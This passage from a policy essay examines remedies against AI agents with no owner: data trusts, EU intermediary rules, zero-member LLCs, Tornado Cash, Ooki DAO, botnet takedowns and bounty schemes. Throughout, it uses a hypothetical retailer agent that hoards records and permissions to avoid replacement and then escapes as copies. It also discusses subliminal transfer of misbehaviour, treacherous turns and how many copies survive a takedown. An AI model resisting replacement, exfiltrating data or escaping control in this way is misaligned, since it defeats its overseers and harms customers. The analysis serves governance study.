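A developer the trust refuses could also use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues trained a capable open model on only 1,000 questions with reasoning written by a Google model, which took 26 minutes on 16 chips. On competition mathematics, the resulting model outperformed an early version of OpenAI's first reasoning model. The open model had already been trained on a vast amount of text, so distillation improved its reasoning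 but did not replace that earlier training.

American companies have tried to stop rivals from distilling their models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation (The Next Web, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic bar customers from using their models' outputs to build competitors.

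Sources disagree about how much the Chinese companies gained from distillation. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) quotes an unnamed US official who called it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was one factor among several. In talks in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

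Whichever side is right, the episode counts against the public trust. The trust could forbid its licensees to let others distil their models, but Anthropic already had a strong commercial reason to prevent this and found millions of exchanges only after they had happened. A national trust also has no authority over a developer abroad.

Distillation may pass on bad habits as well as abilities. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists became fond of owls too, although the lists never mentioned them. Bad behaviour also spread this way from a model trained to misbehave, even after the researchers removed numbers with ugly associations. The effect disappeared when the two models were built on different base models, so a Chinese company that distils Claude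 into its own model would probably not pick up traits in this way. But a developer that uses one of its models to train a closely related successor could pass on a tendency to hoard, which a trust would not find by inspecting the data.

The gate is therefore weak for general text, the data Chan and colleagues most wanted to control. It might still work for scarce data, such as medical records or new ratings from skilled workers.

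### What became of the pilots

Governments, universities and cooperatives have tried parts of the bottom-up design. The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit, ran three pilots with government money from December 2018 to March 2019. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, one concerned food waste, one concerned energy and parking data in the London borough of Greenwich, and one concerned wildlife recordings that might help stop illegal trade. The pilots were about sharing organisations' data, not pooling people's rights. The lawyers who advised the ODI concluded that trust law was the wrong tool, because data cannot be the property of a trust. Delacroix and Lawrence reply that data need not be property, because a trust would hold rights, as trusts already do with bank accounts.

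The best survey of such projects is Aapti Institute and the Open Data Institute's *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts* (2021). Of the 22 people who answered as builders or operators of a project, seven said their project had all six functions of a data trust, including expert trustees with a duty of loyalty. The researchers looked into these seven and could not confirm that any was an operating trust. Half the projects had 1,000 members or fewer, and most were funded by grants, public money or private investment.

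The survey also describes three working projects, none of which had independent trustees in the legal sense.

- Driver's Seat, a cooperative founded in Colorado in 2019, pooled data from drivers for companies such as Uber and Lyft. Drivers held at least 51% of the seats on the board, which approved every sale of data. In 2021 its only income came from selling combined travel data to public authorities.
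- Open Humans, an American non-profit founded in 2015, had 12,364 members in September 2021. Each member decided which research projects could use their data, and the community could remove a project. Foundations paid for it.
- MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative also founded in 2015, let members store health data and choose which medical studies received them. Members paid 40 francs to join, but most of the money seems to have come from grants and private investors.

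Members of the three groups seem to have had clear reasons to take part, such as higher earnings or medical research. None of the groups existed mainly to refuse companies access to data, and Open Humans and MIDATA let each member choose which studies to join.

The Data Trusts Initiative, a later British programme, chose its first projects in 2022. One was meant to help the fishing town of Brixham manage its own data, and another to handle data from a study of Scottish pregnancies and babies (University of Cambridge's *How can we… use AI to support clinical decision-making in intensive care?* (2023)). The third followed up the NHS opt-outs. Researchers at the University of Manchester surveyed patients and doctors, built a website through which people could control the use of their records, and tested it with two focus groups. Participants broadly supported the idea, but the researchers found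 that people would need a lot of education about health data before they could use such a system. The project produced a proposal but apparently no trust with members. Redhead, Bowden and colleagues develop the proposal into a case for a charitable trust in *Unlocking the promise of UK health data*.

Nobody seems to have published a decision by a data trustee to refuse a company, so there is little evidence about whether trustees would negotiate hard, and even less about whether they would notice a misbehaving agent. Some experts in the survey suspected that demand for trusts came mostly from experts. Delacroix and Lawrence anticipated low uptake and considered enrolling people in a publicly funded trust by default, as some countries do with pensions, but warned that this would be paternalistic unless people could leave easily.

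### The EU's rules for data intermediaries

EU law regulates a looser version of the data trust, called data intermediation services, which connect people or companies that hold data with those who want to use it. The Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, requires providers to notify a national authority, keep the service in a separate legal entity and not use the data for their own purposes. A provider that helps people exercise their data rights must act in those people's best interests. This duty is close to a trustee's duty of loyalty, but each person keeps their rights and cannot waive them.

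Few providers seem to have come forward. The only available count, 27 against an expected 100 to 150, comes from SealMetrics' *Data Intermediation Services*, a software vendor's guide and therefore a weak source.

The European Commission wants lighter rules. Its Digital Omnibus proposal would move the Act's provisions into another law, the Data Act, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. Registration would become voluntary, and only registered providers could use the official label, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects in *The Digital Omnibus reopens the EU data acquis* that the label could become nominal if fewer enforceable duties come with it. That objection seems right, because a provider that wanted to exploit its members' data could stay unregistered.

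The change is not yet law, so the present duty to notify still applies. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) describes a June draft from two parliamentary committees that contains new rules on intermediaries. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states agreed their position in October, but that final negotiations cannot start until the Parliament settles on its own. *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish business lobby Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that a split in the Parliament's largest group had halted talks there.

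None of these rules covers the retailer, because it sells furniture and does not act as an intermediary. They would cover a company that held its customers' data on their behalf, and any agent it used to do so.

### A trust that holds the retailer's customer records

Suppose the retailer's 40,000 customers had joined a trust that kept their records on its own computers. The retailer would hold only the records the law requires, such as invoices, and its agent would ask the trust for a name or address whenever a customer wrote in.

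While the agent is inside the firm, the trustees could see it requesting records that match no customer's message and cut it off without knowing why it requested them or whether anybody gained. The retailer could look for the same pattern in its own logs, but the trustees would have less reason to delay, because interrupting the service would not lose them sales. The trust would also spoil the agent's plan, because staff locked out of accounts could restore them from the trust's copy.

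Cutting off access does not bring back records that the agent has already copied, so a daily limit matters more. If the trust released at most 200 records a day, enough for ordinary enquiries, the agent would need 200 days to copy all 40,000. In six weeks it could copy 8,400, about a fifth.

If the agent is out of control, the trustees can cancel its copies' credentials, as the online marketplace could, without customers having to wait for a court. The copies would keep the records they already had. An ownerless agent would get nothing from a trust that releases data only to known recipients, unless it posed as a customer. Leaked names and addresses would make that easier, so the trust would need to check identities carefully.

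The main objection to such a trust is that it would put a lot of data in one place. If it served a hundred shops, an agent that broke in would find far more than any one retailer holds. Delacroix and Lawrence acknowledge that expertise in secure storage is scarce and expect many trusts to rely on commercial suppliers. A trust might also use an agent to answer its members, perhaps on the same rented model, and the trustees' duty of loyalty would not stop that agent from hoarding. The trustees would need someone else to monitor their systems.

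A trust could avoid this danger by leaving the records with the retailer and managing only the customers' rights, but then it could not cut the agent off. It would have to send requests to staff who do not know about the hidden copies. Trustees might still do better than customers acting alone. Delacroix and Lawrence cite a study in which a second request sometimes produced data that an organisation had left out of its first answer, and trustees could send second requests for every customer.

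## AI agents with no owner

A data trust can refuse to release records to an agent that nobody can identify, but it cannot make anyone stop the agent or pay for the damage. Most remedies have to be imposed on an operator or a developer, and nobody can find either in the ownerless version of the furniture retailer's case, where the copies run on stolen weights under invented names.

### How an agent loses its owner

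*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) describes three ways an AI agent could end up with no owner. Owners may lose track of an agent that carries no information about them, as people lose a pet without a tag. An agent may create another agent and leave no link between the two. Or somebody may deliberately build an untraceable agent and let it pay its own expenses from an anonymous cryptocurrency account.

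People could easily lose track of who owns an AI agent. Fagan imagines an automated newsletter that collects articles, emails them to subscribers and takes their payments. If the records of its ownership vanished, it would carry on as before. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that earns enough to cover its server costs and keeps running for years after its owner has died.

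Agents that create agents could make actions hard to trace, even in an ordinary home. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a user who lets an assistant speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' agents. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the connection.

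The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Fagan discusses, expects some owners to renounce their agents to escape tax while still enjoying the agents' work. Such an agent still has a hidden owner who gains from it and has endorsed what it does, so a court could take the profit once investigators found that person. Tracing payments doesn't help with the retailer's copies, because the copies pay only the people who rent out the computers.

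### Companies with no members

An AI agent with no owner might still be able to run a company. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, argues that American law may already allow this. The owners of a limited liability company (LLC), called members, can arrange its management almost as they like. Someone could found an LLC, sign an operating agreement that commits it to do whatever a certain program decides, and then withdraw, leaving the company with no members and the program running it.

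The obvious obstacle is that the model statute behind more than twenty states' LLC laws dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern (2019), in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, points out that the operating agreement may change this rule. New York allows 180 days "or such other period" as the agreement provides. One permissive state would be enough, because the law of the state where a company was formed governs its internal affairs wherever it does business.

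Fagan is less sure that such a company could lawfully continue beyond the 90 days, and notes that an ordinary corporation needs human directors. Bayern replies that a judge would struggle to find anyone entitled to object. For example, a woman who sold her house to an LLC run by software would have been paid, so she would have little basis for demanding the house back. The same result could also be achieved by keeping a single human member who never intervened.

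LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, expects companies run by algorithms to do best in crime, since a program can't be jailed. A program could also hide behind the company's identity when it trades. Most American states register companies without finding out who controls them, and a company could move to another state to avoid rules. Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, finds that no jurisdiction has legislated specifically on companies run by algorithms, though he counts rules on disclosing a company's real owners as a partial answer. Those rules are now weaker in the United States, because the Treasury exempted American companies from its disclosure rule in March 2025.

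Bayern has in mind a responsible designer who sets up a company so that other people can sue it, while LoPucki has in mind an agent that uses the company to hide. Bayern's company has a registered address and a bank account, and a state could let it continue only if it paid its court judgments. If the retailer's escaped copies formed an LLC, their victims would be slightly better off, since they would have an account to freeze. But the LLC would also help the copies rent computers, because a cloud provider that checks its customers' identities might catch an invented person and still accept a genuine company with nobody behind it.

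### Tornado Cash

The US Treasury has already tried to act against software that nobody could change. Tornado Cash is a set of programs, called smart contracts, on the Ethereum blockchain, a public record that thousands of computers maintain together. Users pay cryptocurrency into a shared pool and withdraw the same amount to a different address, so outsiders cannot easily tell who paid whom. In 2020 the developers permanently gave up their power to alter or delete the pools, in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. North Korean hackers laundered stolen money through the pools, and in 2022 the Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list.

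The sanctions law let the Treasury block property in which a foreigner has an interest. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, Willett (2024) wrote for a federal appeals court that Tornado Cash's unchangeable contracts were not property, because nobody could own them or stop others from using them. The Treasury argued that Tornado Cash profited from the contracts. Willett replied that any fees came through separate contracts, which people could still change, and that the pools paid their creators nothing. The pools also kept running under the sanctions, and the North Koreans could still withdraw their money.

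The sanctions did affect suppliers. In August 2022 GitHub, which hosts software projects, removed the Tornado Cash code, and Circle, which issues a digital dollar, froze funds at the listed addresses. Neither company controlled the pools, but both made them harder to use.

The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. According to Reed Smith's *The Fifth Circuit limits OFAC's ability to sanction crypto transactions*, the ruling left the Justice Department's power to prosecute largely untouched. In August 2025 a jury convicted one developer, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the money-laundering and sanctions charges. A Dutch court had already sentenced another developer, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison. The authorities had more success against the developers than against the code, but prosecution would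 be no use against an agent whose makers nobody can find.

*Van Loon* is a limited obstacle to stopping the retailer's copies, because their weights are files on particular computers, and the owners of those computers can delete the files or shut the machines down. The ruling would matter more if the copies kept their savings or instructions in an unchangeable smart contract. Legislators could require designers to make such contracts changeable. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* describes legislation under which contracts used by organisations that run through software must "be capable of upgrade or amendment". If the designer follows that rule, somebody can still obey an order to change the contract.

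### Ooki DAO

A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a group whose members vote with digital tokens and whose software carries out the results. Ooki DAO controlled a service for betting on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. The company that founded the service handed it to the token holders in 2021. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, alleged that the founders did this to put the service beyond the reach of enforcement.

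The CFTC sued the DAO in California in September 2022. Since the DAO had no address, the regulator delivered the papers through the help chat on the DAO's website and a post in its online forum. The judge accepted that the CFTC could sue the DAO as an unincorporated association, like a club, but told the CFTC to serve the two founders as well, because they held tokens. Nobody appeared for the DAO. In June 2023 the judge entered a default judgment with a penalty of $643,542, a trading ban and an order to take the website down.

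A web host can carry out such an order even if no token holder ever responds. But removing a website does not remove contracts from a blockchain, so people could still use the contracts directly if they knew how. Customers who had lost money in a $55 million theft from the same service separately sued the token holders. In March 2023, a federal judge allowed the claim to proceed on the theory that the holders might be partners in a business.

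Both suits treated the people who vote as a group that could be held responsible. That works only if people vote, because a court could not fine a group of programs as an association of persons. The default judgment is also a weak precedent because no defendant argued the other side.

### Botnets and ships

Courts have gone further against botnets, networks of infected computers that take instructions from a distant operator. In February 2010 Microsoft sued 27 unnamed defendants over Waledac, a botnet that sent spam. Without warning the defendants, a federal judge in Virginia ordered VeriSign, the company that runs the .com registry, to disconnect more than 270 domain names through which the infected computers received instructions. The order covered VeriSign because it could cut the connection, although Microsoft had not accused it of anything.

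In 2011 Microsoft obtained a similar order against another spam botnet, Rustock, and went with US marshals to seize servers from hosting companies. It later offered $250,000 for information about the operators. Rustock stayed down. In 2020 Microsoft and its partners eliminated 94% of the Trickbot botnet's main servers, but it was spreading again within months.

A little arithmetic explains how that can happen. Suppose each takedown removes a share f of an agent's copies, and each survivor makes r new ones before the next takedown. The number of copies shrinks only if

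(1 − f)(1 + r) < 1.

With f at 94%, the survivors recover fully if each makes about sixteen new copies, which is much easier for a program that can open accounts than for a person. To work, a takedown has to be nearly complete or repeated quickly. An agent could also prepare for one, as the Glupteba botnet did by storing backup addresses for its servers in the Bitcoin blockchain, where nobody could delete them.

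The retailer's customers could follow Microsoft's example, sue unnamed defendants and ask a judge to order the cloud provider to close the copies' accounts. They would have to find the accounts, but they would not have to prove who controlled them or that anybody gained. A lawyer might object that unnamed defendants are still people, and there may be nobody behind the copies.

Maritime law has long allowed a court to arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim, even if the owner is abroad or hides behind a chain of companies. Leibo and colleagues suggest treating an ownerless agent the same way, by seizing its money or "arresting" its software. They would give the agent a form of legal personhood for this purpose, which seems unnecessary. As *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) points out, a case against a ship or a cask of wine binds everyone with an interest in the object without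 giving it legal standing. American trademark law already allows a suit against a domain name if its holder cannot be found.

In April 2021 a federal judge in Texas let the FBI delete programs that hackers had left on hundreds of private servers, without first asking the servers' owners. A similar warrant could cover agents running on hacked computers, where no cloud provider is in charge. But unlike a ship, which has to enter a port where a court can seize it, an agent can stay on servers in countries whose courts will not help.

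### Finders keepers

Fagan would use property law to make someone answerable for an ownerless agent. An agent that can be traced to the agent it came from would belong to whoever made that earlier agent, as a calf belongs to the owner of the cow. An untraceable agent on a private server would belong to the server's owner. In a public cloud, it would belong to the first person to take custody of it, as a wild animal belongs to the hunter who catches it. Custody means decrypted access to the code, which is easy to check. Amazon would not become the owner merely by hosting the agent, because without that access it has no more control than anybody else.

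The new owner would pay the agent's taxes and be responsible for its accidents. If catching the agent cost more than it was worth, governments or charities could offer a bounty. Fagan sees no point in making the state the automatic owner, because it would own the agent before catching it and would have no competitors pushing it to act quickly. Anti-hacking law and cloud contracts currently forbid much of what people would do to catch these agents, and he suggests changing them.

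The rule suits the orphaned newsletter, which earns money and harms nobody. The retailer's copies earn nothing worth having, and whoever caught them would acquire the liability too. A hunter who must spend c for a probability p of success will join in only if the bounty b satisfies

b > c/p − v,

where v is what the captured agent is worth. At a cost of €20,000, a one-in-ten chance and an agent worth nothing, the bounty has to exceed €200,000 before anyone sensible bothers.

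Copying causes more trouble, because capturing one copy of an agent, unlike capturing a fox, leaves the others running. A bounty for every copy would reward hunters for letting the agent spread, or for making copies themselves, which is easy for anyone who has the weights. A bounty for only the last copy avoids this, but nobody can prove that a copy is the last. Permission to break into cloud accounts to look for other copies would also let hunters into accounts that belong to somebody, so a warrant looks safer.

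A new owner also inherits the agent's behaviour. Having the weights does not show the owner what goals the agent is pursuing, and methods for removing unwanted behaviour from a finished model are unreliable. The owner can switch off the captured copy, which may be all that the victims need. An owner who wanted the agent's revenue would be reluctant to do that, and might find the agent hoarding permissions again the next time someone considered replacing it. But the agent would then be inside a firm, and a court could order its owner to stop it.

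Capturing a copy might also let investigators recognise the stolen model and identify its developer, a use Fagan does not emphasise. The developer could not switch off the remaining copies, but a court could ask how carefully it had guarded the weights.

### Companies run by AIs and owned by people

Arbel and colleagues want agents to have owners from the start. Their "A-corp" is a company that AIs run and identifiable people own. It can hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. An act on its behalf has legal effect only if it carries a digital certificate. The owners give the certificate to an AI manager, which can pass limited powers to other agents. Anyone harmed could trace a certified act to the owners, who might be liable if they could reasonably have prevented the harm.

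The scheme is also meant to influence the agents themselves. Whatever an agent's goals, it needs money and computing power, and an A-corp would lose both by breaking the law. Arbel and colleagues therefore expect its managers to avoid lawsuits and to share control only with AIs that have the same goals. Badly run A-corps would go broke. Brensing proposes a related design, in which people control a holding company that contains the AI-run company, and is developing a pilot with EU limited companies.

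Fines would somewhat deter the retailer's agent under this arrangement, because losing its resources could threaten its continued operation. But a company that can buy its own servers would also help an agent trying to avoid replacement. The agent could use lawful property for the purpose that hoarded permissions served before. Arbel and colleagues consider the objection that an AI might make a "treacherous turn", behaving well until it can safely stop.

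An agent trying to stay untraceable will not register. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption will not be enough and turn to legal mandates. Nobody can enforce a mandate against an ownerless agent, so the mandate would have to bind the businesses that deal with agents. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose a registry that ties every AI system to an identified legal person, and argue that organisations should admit only registered agents. An agent with no clear owner could not register, so participating banks, shops and cloud companies would turn it away.

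This is a sounder use of registration than hoping that the agent will come forward. But it works only as well as the checks, and an agent could look for a supplier that makes none. Blycha and colleagues also cite work that Anthropic published in October 2026 on whether models can copy themselves without a data centre. If they can, a registry at the big cloud companies would miss some of them. Schnader's *Mal-Who?* (2021) combines an AI registry with universal jurisdiction, which would let any state act against malicious software entities that conceal their links to people. That would leave fewer safe havens, if states agreed to it.

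### What the critics' remedies can still reach

Break-ups, data rights, deletion orders and royalties for a public data trust cannot be applied to an AI agent with no owner, because each requires an identifiable company. Zuboff's proposed ban on secretly collecting data would still reduce the data the agent could steal, and data trusts and platforms could still refuse it access.

The remedies that still work when an agent has no owner depend on other organisations that can obey a court. The botnet orders also depend on such organisations. They apply to computers and domain names, which matter more to an ownerless agent than personal data does.

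Organised refusal could restrain some agents with no owner. An agent that funds itself needs customers, and Fagan's newsletter would lose its servers if enough subscribers cancelled. Bayern's example of self-supporting software, a network of vending machines, has to hire people to refill them, and those workers could strike without finding out who, if anyone, was behind the machines. But the retailer's escaped copies employ nobody, and if they raised money by selling nonexistent sofas, customers would not know there was anything to boycott until they had paid.
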